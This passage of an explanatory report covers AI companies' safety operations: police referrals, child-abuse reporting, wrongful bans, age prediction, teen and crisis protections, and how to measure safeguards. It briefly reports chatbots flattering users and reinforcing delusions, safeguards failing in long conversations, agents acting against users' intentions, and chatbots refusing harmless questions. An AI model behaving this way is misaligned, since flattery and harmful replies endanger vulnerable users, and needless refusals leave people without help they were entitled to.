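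As with detection, a looser threshold for police referrals catches more attackers at the cost of more false alarms, which here are reports on people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose investigators assess 1,000 serious cases in a quarter, and 10 of those users would otherwise attack someone. With invented but plausible results, the old and new kinds of rule might compare like this:

| Rule for a report | People reported | Future attackers among them | Other people reported | Attackers missed |
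|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user must state target, means and timing | 20 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Investigators judge the whole account | 200 | 8 | 192 | 2 |

The looser rule catches four more attackers and reports 176 more people who posed no danger, or 44 for each extra attacker. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on how the police respond. Most people would probably accept 44 brief visits from an officer and a nurse to prevent a murder, but far fewer would accept 44 armed raids or 44 people being held for 54 days.

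Police want companies to alert them early, because they can compare a chat with criminal records and gun licences that the company can't see. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have long argued that police should need a warrant to read private messages, and a voluntary referral gives police those messages without one. The risk to the user also depends on the country, since a report that leads to a welfare check in Vancouver could lead to a beating elsewhere.

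Clinicians have faced this problem since *Tarasoff*, and many worry that patients will stop confiding in them. The economist Griffin Edwards found in 2014 that mandatory duty-to-warn laws in American states raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients became less open or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is a single study of therapists, and chatbot users may react differently, but it is a reason to doubt that more reporting always saves lives. OpenAI says it takes advice from psychiatrists, police and civil-liberties experts, but its post doesn't describe where they disagreed.

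On balance, the flexible criteria seem better than the old ones, since someone planning an attack has no reason to mention all three elements to a chatbot. The company can reduce the harm to innocent people by sending referrals that separate what the user wrote from what the investigator inferred, mention signs of mental illness, and include ChatGPT's replies. The Brazilian man's lawyer complains that investigators received only his client's side of the conversation. The company should also ask the police what they found, because otherwise it can't learn whether its criteria identify dangerous people or only people who write alarming things.

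### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

American law leaves companies much less discretion over child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires an online service that learns of apparent abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. The duty covers computer-generated images that look like photographs of real children. Since 2024 it has also covered child sex trafficking and the enticement of children, and companies must keep the contents of a report for a year. A very large service that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that.

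The law does not require companies to search for such material. If it did, courts might treat companies as acting for the government, and their searches could need a warrant. Most large services search voluntarily, and they must report what they find.

A report may contain information about the user and the child as well as the material itself, according to OpenAI. The center reviews the report and passes it to a law enforcement agency. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 (OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*), or about 700 a day, compared with two or three police referrals a day for violence. One user or one image can lead to several reports, so the figures don't show how many people were involved. But the gap makes sense, because possessing the material is itself a crime and nobody has to predict what the user will do.

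Reviewers need special instructions for these cases. Pasting a screenshot into an ordinary work ticket would create another illegal copy, so only trained staff should open the material, in a system built for it. In the blackmail case, a reviewer who suspects that the victim is under 18 should pass the case to these staff at once, without waiting to prove her age.

### When the police ask first

Sometimes the police contact the company before it has noticed anything. In the United States, OpenAI's policy for government agencies (OpenAI, 2026) requires a subpoena, court order or similar document for account details, and a warrant or its equivalent for conversations. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland contract with an Irish company, which requires an order from an Irish judge. Foreign police generally have to go through a treaty or another government channel, though OpenAI and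 the Irish company may sometimes accept a foreign order directly.

OpenAI will preserve an account's data for 90 days while American police obtain the legal paperwork, and for another 90 days if they ask. It tells users about a demand for their data before disclosing any, unless the law forbids this or the notice could put someone in danger.

In an emergency, OpenAI may disclose data without a court order if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. The police must explain why they can't get an order in time. OpenAI says it received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. That could mean the company is strict or that most of the requests were poor. Some caution is sensible because criminals forge such requests. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given user data to hackers posing as police. Staff should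 call the officer back on a number they found independently, however urgent the request sounds.

British Columbia ran into the limits of these rules when OpenAI refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history. The province's attorney general made the refusal public as she announced its lawsuit (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). In December a U.S. federal judge ordered the release of the shooter's conversations in the court filings, with narrow redactions (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Bot Mutiny adds that OpenAI had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, which limits what email and messaging services may disclose, and that the judge found OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If courts decide that it doesn't, the privacy of chats will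 depend more on each company's own policy.

### Wrong suspensions

On 5 June 2026, some users were locked out of ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tools because an issue had caused "some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended", according to OpenAI's status page. *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the page by the monitoring service Pingoru, shows that OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC, acknowledged the wrongful suspensions at 15:19 and announced a full recovery at 16:09. Five hours later, it was still finding more affected users. OpenAI closed the incident the next morning, almost 17 hours after it began. Its updates did not give the cause or the number of accounts affected.

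Some users who appealed early say they ended up worse off than those who waited. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) describes appealing quickly and receiving a refusal that seemed automatic. OpenAI's support staff then said they could not override a final decision, even if the appeal came before the wider fix. They also said that this ban came a day before the mass error and that a specialised team had reviewed it manually.

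*Account Deactivated* describes another user, rvarella, who received a ban notice on 5 June. Support first recommended a second appeal, which the user said the system wouldn't accept. Support later wrote that the outcome stood and that it could not explain the decision. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, a paying subscriber suspended on 25 June says every appeal brought only an automated reply.

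These users may have broken the rules, and OpenAI can't discuss their chats on a public forum. But outsiders can't tell a correct ban from a mistaken one, and the users say they don't know what they did.

Appeals are hard to judge well because most of them should be refused, and reviewers soon come to expect that. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts in a week and 2% of the bans are mistakes. If half of the 200 wrongly banned users and 10% of the other 9,800 appeal, reviewers receive 1,080 appeals, of which 100 should succeed.

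A working appeal therefore needs several things that a form with an automatic reply doesn't provide:

- The notice names the rule and the approximate date of the conversation. It can leave out how the company detected it.
- A person who didn't make the original decision reads the account's history and answers by a stated deadline.
- The user can download their work while banned, except for illegal material, and gets a refund for unused time.
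- If the user had an agent running, the notice lists its unfinished tasks, so that a mistaken ban doesn't also cost them a hotel room.
- Staff can reopen a "final" decision when new facts appear. After a mass error, they recheck every ban from that period, including those already appealed.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain about a decision, and platforms may not decide those complaints by automated means alone. These rules don't cover search engines, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT as one, so it is unclear how far its users can rely on them. A company can adopt the same standard anyway, and test its appeals process by mixing bans it knows were mistaken into the queue. If reviewers uphold most of those bans, the process isn't working.

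## Protecting children and people in distress

Reviewers who look for rule violations won't help a 14-year-old who asks for diet tips or a man who writes that his family would be better off without him, because neither has broken a rule. The company needs to know roughly which users are children, and its model has to respond well to a crisis within seconds, usually with no staff watching.

### Ways to learn a user's age

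| Method | Main error | What the user gives up | How a child gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Finds only the children who tell the truth | A date of birth | Types an earlier year |
| Prediction from behaviour | Misjudges adults with teenage habits, and the reverse | Analysis of topics and habits | Uses a parent's account |
| Face estimation | Off by several years, so weak around 18 | A live picture | Borrows an older face |
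| Identity document | Rarely wrong about the date, but shuts out people without papers | A name, a picture and an official document | Borrows a document, if nobody compares it with a face |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2024 that the best program it tested for estimating age from faces was off by about three years on average. A service that wants to keep out 17-year-olds may therefore accept only faces that look 25 or older, and ask most 20-year-olds for an identity document. Some checks are also easy to fool. In 2025, British users of the chat service Discord got past its face check by using a video game character's face.

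OpenAI uses all four methods. It asks for a date of birth, and in January 2026 it began predicting age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals such as account age, active hours and stated age, and says that ChatGPT defaults to "a safer experience" when the system is unsure. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a person discusses. Adults the system mistakes for teenagers can send a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company.

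*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now also repeats the prediction as new signals arrive. This catches some children whom the system missed at first, but it also gives the system more chances to misjudge adults. If each monthly check misjudged 0.5% of adults, independently of earlier checks, nearly 6% would be misjudged at least once within a year.

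### What a 5% error rate costs

Suppose a product has 100 million users, of whom 10 million are minors. A predictor finds 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

- Minors found: 10 million × 90% = 9 million
- Minors missed: 1 million
- Adults wrongly restricted: 90 million × 5% = 4.5 million
- Adults among all those restricted: 4.5 ÷ 13.5 = one third

The company can move the threshold, but every setting is bad for somebody:

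| Setting | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults among those restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 70% of minors, flags 1% of adults | 3 million | 0.9 million | 11% |
| Finds 90%, flags 5% | 1 million | 4.5 million | 33% |
| Finds 98%, flags 15% | 0.2 million | 13.5 million | 58% |

Defaulting to the safer experience moves a product towards the bottom row. Outsiders can't tell where ChatGPT falls, and Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to including the predictor's error rates in its coming safety reports. Outsiders have only complaints to go on, which show that errors happen but not how often. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode, and Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) says a similar system at YouTube wrongly caught "countless" adult accounts.

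Appeals reduce the harm to adults, but they also let some minors through. In the example, suppose 60% of the wrongly restricted adults appeal, and so do one in ten of the 9 million minors. That makes 3.6 million checks, which would cost $3.6 million at an assumed $1 each, an amount a company of this size can easily afford. If the check wrongly rejects 5% of the adults who appeal, 135,000 stay restricted, along with the 1.8 million who never appeal. If 10% of the minors who appeal pass with an older sibling's help, 90,000 minors have accounts that the company believes belong to adults. ChatGPT stops predicting the age of verified users, so the system would not catch them later.

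The privacy risk is harder to quantify. OpenAI says Persona deletes selfies and documents within seven days. Quick deletion helps a lot but doesn't eliminate the risk. If the 3.6 million appeals came evenly over a year, Persona would still hold about 69,000 people's images at any moment. Discord said in October 2025 that a breach at a contractor may have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal an age decision.

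OpenAI receives either a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the pictures. For an adult, it would only need to know that the person is over 18.

### What changes for a teenager

Since August 2026, ChatGPT has placed users in a version called ChatGPT for Teens if they give an age from 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are minors. This version reduces graphic violence, dangerous challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also says the model should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The teen version shows no advertisements and has break reminders, a warning before a teenager uploads a private picture, and prompts that steer teenagers from homework shortcuts towards guided study.

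On 30 October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looks harmless and the account shows no sign of violent intent. It will also give adults less detail about past mass attacks and how the attackers obtained their weapons. The rule for teenagers makes detection simpler because the system doesn't have to infer their intent. But if the filter is too broad, it could also block a teenager's questions for a school essay on medieval siege engines.

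Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off memory, and choose whether OpenAI trains models on the conversations. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* reports that they can also control voice mode and group chats. Parents can't read the conversations, but they may receive a limited notice about possible self-harm or an eating disorder. Since July, they may also receive an alert if OpenAI closes the child's account over violence. OpenAI is working on another alert for paused accounts.

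These controls work only while the teenager's account is linked to a parent's. A teenager can unlink the account, and although the parent gets a notice, alerts about self-harm presumably stop. Children whose parents never link an account have only the default protections, and they may include many of those who most need an adult's attention.

Notifying a parent can also harm the child. A girl who tells ChatGPT that she cuts herself because of her father might be worse off if the notice goes to him. Limiting what the notice contains helps a little. Trained staff should decide whether to send it, and they need to be able to refer her to a helpline instead when the parent seems to be the danger.

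Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that specialists want OpenAI to prove it deserves trust before they give such products the benefit of the doubt. As a first step, OpenAI now publishes test results for teenage users in its system cards. Those tests use accounts that the system already treats as minors' accounts, so good scores would not apply to the 1 million minors in the example whom the predictor missed.

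### Agents for minors

OpenAI's dots are for adults only. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* compares adult and teen settings for advertising, search, video and health data, but gives no separate rules for agents. It does show that eligible teenagers in the United States can already link their Apple Health data and medical records to ChatGPT. The health feature is on by default, and a parent with a linked account can turn it off.

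If 2% of the 1 million missed minors had a plan that includes an agent, 20,000 children would have an agent despite an adults-only rule. Besides showing them unsuitable material, an agent could arrange a meeting with a stranger or spend a parent's money. In most American states, a minor can cancel most contracts, so a shop might have to take back what the agent bought.

Age prediction seems good enough for deciding who may read a gory story, but a company should ask for stronger proof of age before it gives an agent a payment card or an email account. That way, only adults who want those features have to give up the extra privacy. If a company offers agents to teenagers, comparing prices and finding library books are reasonable first tasks. A parent should approve each purchase, and the agent should refuse to contact people the family doesn't know.

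### How many people are in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress. It had written detailed guides to what such conversations look like, reviewed them with outside clinicians, and used them to estimate how often the signs appear in ChatGPT's traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these shares of the people active in a given week:

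- 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
- 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.
- 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

The groups overlap. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the first two shares at 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on the 800 million weekly users at the time. The same shares of today's 1.2 billion weekly users would be 1.8 million and 840,000 people, but the shares may well have changed because both the users and the model have.

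OpenAI calls these initial estimates and warns that small differences in method can change them a lot. Such cases are a small share of users, so even a low error rate can distort the count. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.05% of users would add 400,000 people, a third of the figure for suicidal planning. Missing half the real cases would make the count too low, and people who hide their intentions aren't counted at all. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many of these people would have been ill or suicidal without it. But they do show that enough users are in crisis that a product team can't leave the problem for later.

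### Responding to a crisis

A model needs to recognise when a user may be thinking about suicide, even if they haven't used the word. A good reply takes the user seriously, asks whether they are in immediate danger, gives the number of a local helpline and encourages them to contact someone they trust. The model should continue the conversation without giving information that would help the user hurt themselves.

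Users who express delusions need a different reply. In OpenAI's example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model acknowledges that he is frightened, tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers calming exercises and suggests that he talk to a doctor or a friend. It avoids agreeing with him or mocking him.

Product features can supplement the model's own safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began moving some conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it says follow safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI also planned to let users name a trusted contact. If an agent's user is in crisis, the agent should hold back irreversible actions, such as cancelling the user's insurance or sending a farewell letter the user had scheduled, and a person should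 review the case.

OpenAI tested its October 2025 update on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, which an automated system graded. Clinicians separately compared answers from the new model with those of GPT-4o. Converting the automated scores into failures gives this comparison:

| Area | Failures before, automated grading | Failures after | Fall in failures | Fall in undesired answers, judged by clinicians |
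|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 73% | 8% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | 42% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the automated test used an earlier GPT-5 as its baseline and the clinicians used GPT-4o. Still, the clinicians saw a much smaller improvement, and their judgments are closer to what a patient would want. They also agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases. An automated score of 97% therefore means the model follows OpenAI's guide closely, but a good clinician might still dislike some of those answers. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, so the 9% failure rate can't be applied to all 1.2 million people.

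### Long conversations and outside tests

Safeguards tend to weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI admitted this in August 2025, after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company over his suicide. A model may point to a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but after hundreds of messages it can give an answer that breaks its rules. This happens partly because each reply builds on everything before it. If a user has spent three hours describing life as hopeless and the model has been sympathetic throughout, agreeing may be the most natural continuation.

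Small failure rates also add up over many replies, as they do over an agent's many steps. If 99.5% of replies were free of failures, only 37% of 200-reply conversations would be. OpenAI reports "over 95% reliability" on difficult long conversations but doesn't define reliability there. If 95% of conversations went well from start to finish, that would be a good result on hard cases, but if the figure counts single replies, most long conversations would contain at least one bad reply.

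Outside tests found similar weaknesses. In November 2025 the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for teenagers who want mental health support. The chatbots responded fairly well to single, explicit messages but missed signs scattered through longer, more realistic chats. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds, and the group reported in August 2025 that 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT responses to its prompts were harmful. It wrote the prompts to draw out harmful answers, so the figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary child would receive them.

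Researchers at RAND, a research institute, asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated how risky each question was to answer. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the riskiest questions and always answered the safest, but they did not distinguish well among the levels in between. All three tests used models that are now old. In early 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York found that the newer ChatGPT Health showed its crisis message inconsistently. The message appeared more reliably when a simulated patient mentioned no method of suicide than when the patient described one, even though describing a method signals greater risk.

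### Laws on companion chatbots and children

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers systems that give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs across repeated conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, but a general chatbot with memory arguably qualifies. The operator must have and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide, and the procedure must include referrals to crisis services. The operator must also disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human.

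When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. From July 2027, it must report each year how often it referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, also requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. Operators must tell users of all ages that they aren't talking to a person, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

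The three-hour reminders will reach few people, but those few include the heavy users whom the laws are mainly about. California's extra duties have a bigger weakness, because they depend on what the operator "knows", and a company that avoids learning ages would know very little. Another California law, AB 1043, partly closes this gap. As signed in October 2025, it requires operating systems to ask for an age during device setup and to pass an age range to apps from January 2027. A developer who receives this signal counts as knowing the user's age range. The signal still depends on the age that the user, or often a parent, enters. A product team has to decide what to do when the phone's signal indicates an adult but the company's age predictor indicates a 15-year-old. Under AB 1043, the company must generally rely on the phone's signal unless it has clear and convincing information to the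 contrary. A prediction based on bedtimes and homework questions may not meet that standard.

In January 2026, proposals in both states went further than the 2025 laws. OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their rival ballot proposals in California into one that would require companies to estimate users' ages and submit to independent safety audits. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed turning off AI chatbot features for children on social media. A team that builds to the 2025 laws should check the status of both proposals before finalizing its design.

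### The state lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints, and the states have the same lawyers, so the complaints are not the results of eight independent investigations.

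The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They say it reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged people to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT at times discouraged teenagers from confiding in parents or friends (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states still have to prove these allegations.

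The legal claim is mostly about deception. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan explains that the states accuse OpenAI of marketing its products as safe while speeding up safety testing. They want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some states also ask the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show that these models share human values. A consumer protection case about a chatbot seems poorly suited to settling that question.

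OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system is perfect, and that it wants rules for the whole industry. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day. Both figures could be true and the states' concerns could still be valid. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also tell it about suicidal thoughts, and a low average can include a few teenagers who spend five hours a day.

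Pressure on OpenAI comes from more than one party and more than eight states, although all but one of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that 42 joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, when 42 attorneys general were already investigating the company (Stan, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, 2026). By 17 November California had also sued, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Meta settled with nearly every state in August for $18 billion and stronger protections for children, which shows how much such cases can cost even without a verdict.

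### Shut out, exposed or refused

Age checks can intrude on the privacy of adults who have done nothing wrong. Someone who asks ChatGPT about an abortion or an abusive husband may not want to send a picture of her passport to the company's contractor, and some adults have no passport. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that OpenAI has conceded the point, calling its plan "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff". OpenAI's best reply is that an adult mistaken for a teenager keeps the account and can keep using the teen version without proving their age.

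That reply works for graphic role play, but it gets weaker with every useful feature that the company reserves for verified adults. Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* questions whether safety and privacy have to conflict as much as companies assume, and some of the conflict looks avoidable. A company can have the checking service confirm only that someone is over 18, offer a way to prove age without a document, and apply sensible protections to everyone so that fewer depend on age.

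Banning all minors would still rely on the same imperfect age check, and the children who got past it would be using the adult version. A ban would be simpler, though, and some parents would welcome it. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* compares a ban to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until they turned 18, but OpenAI has an interest in making this argument because it gains from teenage users.

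Strict refusals could also do harm, because someone who finally mentions suicide and gets a stock sentence with a phone number may conclude that nobody wants to hear about it. In the RAND test, Gemini often declined to answer even low-risk questions, such as how many people die by suicide each year. The weapons rule for teenagers could fail in a similar way if a girl asks how to keep her brother away from their father's pistol.

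Companies have good reason to withhold methods, because a wrong answer can kill someone and an unhelpful one usually doesn't, but that doesn't justify ending the conversation. When a child asks about a pistol, the model can refuse to discuss how to fire it and still explain how to lock it up, ask what has happened and help her tell an adult. The company's tests should count turning her away as a failure too.

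## Measuring whether the safeguards work and reporting the results

A company's enforcement figures count the actions of its staff and software, such as banning accounts and filing reports. They don't include cases where a chatbot turns away a girl asking about a pistol. A company can also double its bans while its users become less safe. Measures of effect, by contrast, show how much harm remains.

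| Measure of effect | How to calculate it | What can make it look too good |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Harmful cases in a random sample, scaled up to the whole product | A narrow definition of harm |
| Recall | Harmful cases caught, divided by the estimated total | Easy test cases, all in English |
| Time to action | Hours from the first harmful message to the response | A clock that starts at the flag |
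| Share of appeals upheld | Appeals that users win, divided by appeals decided | Reviewers who refuse nearly everyone, so that bans look accurate |
| Harm completed by agents | Unwanted purchases, messages and deletions per million tasks, and the losses nobody reversed | Counting only what users report |

Suppose a blackmailer starts on Monday, a classifier flags him on Friday and a reviewer bans him two hours later. By counting from the flag, the company can truthfully report a response time of two hours, even though he had been blackmailing people for four days.

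Public data is scarcest for agents. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, but nobody can calculate a rate from these without knowing how many tasks went normally and how many incidents went unnoticed. An AI company knows how many tasks its agents ran, and it can estimate the number of unnoticed incidents by comparing a random sample of finished tasks with what the users asked for.

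### Estimating prevalence from a sample

Measuring a common harm is simple. If reviewers read 10,000 random conversations and find 100 harmful ones, the prevalence is about 1%, and chance alone would rarely move the estimate outside 0.8% to 1.2%.

Rare harms are harder to measure. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, about 0.002% of which broke the company's election rules. If that share refers to the whole sample, it is about five conversations, and the true rate could plausibly be a third as high or more than twice as high.

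The violation rate also depends on which conversations are in the denominator. About 0.51% of conversations concerned elections or voting, so the same violations come to roughly one in 250 election conversations. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that election conversations rose above 5% of all conversations on Election Day. Even if people discussing elections broke the rules at the same rate as before, violations would have become about ten times as common among all conversations.

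Weighted sampling gets more information from the same number of reviews. Suppose 50,000 of a product's 500 million daily conversations involve writing blackmail threats. A simple random sample of 10,000 would contain one of them on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. Instead, a classifier can first sort all the conversations by score. Reviewers then read a random sample from each group, with far more from the suspicious groups than their size would justify, and multiply the results back up:

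| Classifier score | Conversations | Reviewed | Harmful ones found | Each review stands for | Estimated harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 50 | 30,000 |
| Middle | 5 million | 5,000 | 15 | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Low | 494.9 million | 3,000 | 0 | 165,000 | 0 |

The high and middle groups together give an estimate of 45,000 harmful conversations, plus or minus about 8,000. The estimate for the low group is much less certain, because finding no harmful conversations in a sample of 3,000 still allows for nearly 500,000 in the whole group. People can't read enough of that group to narrow the range much. But a model that reads the written policy could check three million low-scoring conversations for $30,000, at one cent each. If the group held the missing 5,000 threats, the model would find about 30 of them, which people could then confirm. It would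 find fewer if it missed the same kinds of threats as the classifier.

Without this extra work, the company would overestimate its recall. If its safeguards caught 27,000 threats, recall was 54%, but the company would report 60% if it ignored the low group.

### Why OpenAI's child abuse reports rose

OpenAI sent 75,027 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2025 and 126,597 in the same period a year later, a rise of 69%. The increase could be due to more abuse, more users or better detection, and readers can't tell which from the totals.

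Adjusting for the number of users gives a rough first check. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 500 million in April 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026, and probably numbered about a billion in the spring of 2026. On those figures, reports per million weekly users fell from about 150 to 127. The fall could mean less abuse per user or worse detection. The rate is also crude because many weekly users never upload a picture.

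| Possible reason for the rise | Figure that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| More users | Reports per million images uploaded |
| Better detection | Reports by detection method, and what the old tools would have found in the new uploads |
| More abuse | A higher rate per million uploads when the tools and the hash list stay the same |
| More repeat reports | The number of different users and different files |

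Repeat reports include the supplementary ones that OpenAI sends about severe cases. Whenever the tools change, the most useful exercise would be to run the old and new ones side by side for a month. The tools may well have changed since OpenAI released a new classifier in November 2026.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 15,079 reports for the first half of 2026, including 12,614 from hash matching, 2,018 from a classifier for new material and 193 about other offences such as grooming. These three figures add up to 254 fewer than the total. If the classifier's share rose sharply in the next report while hash matches stayed level, better detection would be the likely reason. Comparison with the previous half-year is harder because Anthropic published 5,005 "pieces of content" for that period instead of a number of reports.

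### Bans and appeals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Much of the increase could come from a wave of sign-ups from one excluded country rather than from a rise in harm, because Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban.

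The appeals are more informative. Users appealed about 3.5% of bans in both periods, but the share of appeals they won rose from 3.3% to 10.6%. Either Anthropic made more mistakes or its reviewers became more willing to admit them. Anthropic could find out by having someone re-examine 2,000 randomly chosen bans. If 20 were wrong, that would suggest about 114,000 bans were mistaken, compared with the 42,000 it overturned.

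Google and Meta published enforcement figures long before they had chatbots. Since 2018, Meta has estimated the prevalence of harmful posts on Facebook by sampling what people view, so widely viewed posts count for more. That weighting makes little sense for a private chat with one reader. Google has published counts of child abuse reports across its services. Figures from either company are useful here only if they cover the Gemini app or Meta AI separately, which company-wide totals don't.

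The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring a measure of whether safeguards work. It requires transparency reports to include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. But OpenAI's report covers only activity in the EU, and Anthropic's covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the Act.

### The promised Community Safety Report

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. According to the commitments Rijo quotes, OpenAI will explain how it trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and other harms, and how effective its safeguards are. It will also include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data".

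OpenAI hasn't said how it will measure whether its safeguards work. Rijo found no commitment to publish account bans, police referrals by country, the number of chats that ChatGPT ends or the error rates of age prediction. OpenAI also hasn't committed to publishing figures for recall, time to action or appeals. It promises "meaningful findings", which lets it decide what counts as meaningful. The report's title is unsettled too, since the announcement also calls it a "Community Safeguards Report".

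Publishing on a regular schedule is still valuable, because a company that reports a number every six months has to explain why the number got worse. This works only if the definitions stay the same. For violence, OpenAI could start by publishing the estimated number of conversations containing credible plans, the share its systems caught, how long it took someone to act, and what the police found after each referral. If it later changes a method, it should calculate the figures for one period using both the old and new methods.

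### Seven chatbots and the midterm elections

Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), by the nonprofit's founder, reports on 151,872 answers about the candidates in 63 close races. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they were close to what voters type.

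In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The rate of wrong or outdated answers varied so much between products that the overall figure is a poor guide to what most users saw. The rate was about 10% for ChatGPT, 25% for Copilot and 33% for Claude. If all seven products gave equally many answers, the other four averaged about 7%.

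Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which programmers use to send requests directly to a model. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) writes for NPR that the nonprofit reported comparable results on the web version. Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. A consumer app may add standing instructions, a web search or a link to an official voting site, and a test without these additions evaluates a product that voters don't use. But if the web results were comparable, the additions didn't help much. Publishing error rates for the developer interface and the web version, based on the same questions asked on the same day, would show whether they did.

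Testers should use ordinary accounts in the actual app, on both free and paid plans, and record the date and version. They should also test an account with a long history, since memory can change the answers. Running the same questions through the developer interface is useful too, because comparing the two sets of answers shows how much the product's own safeguards contribute.

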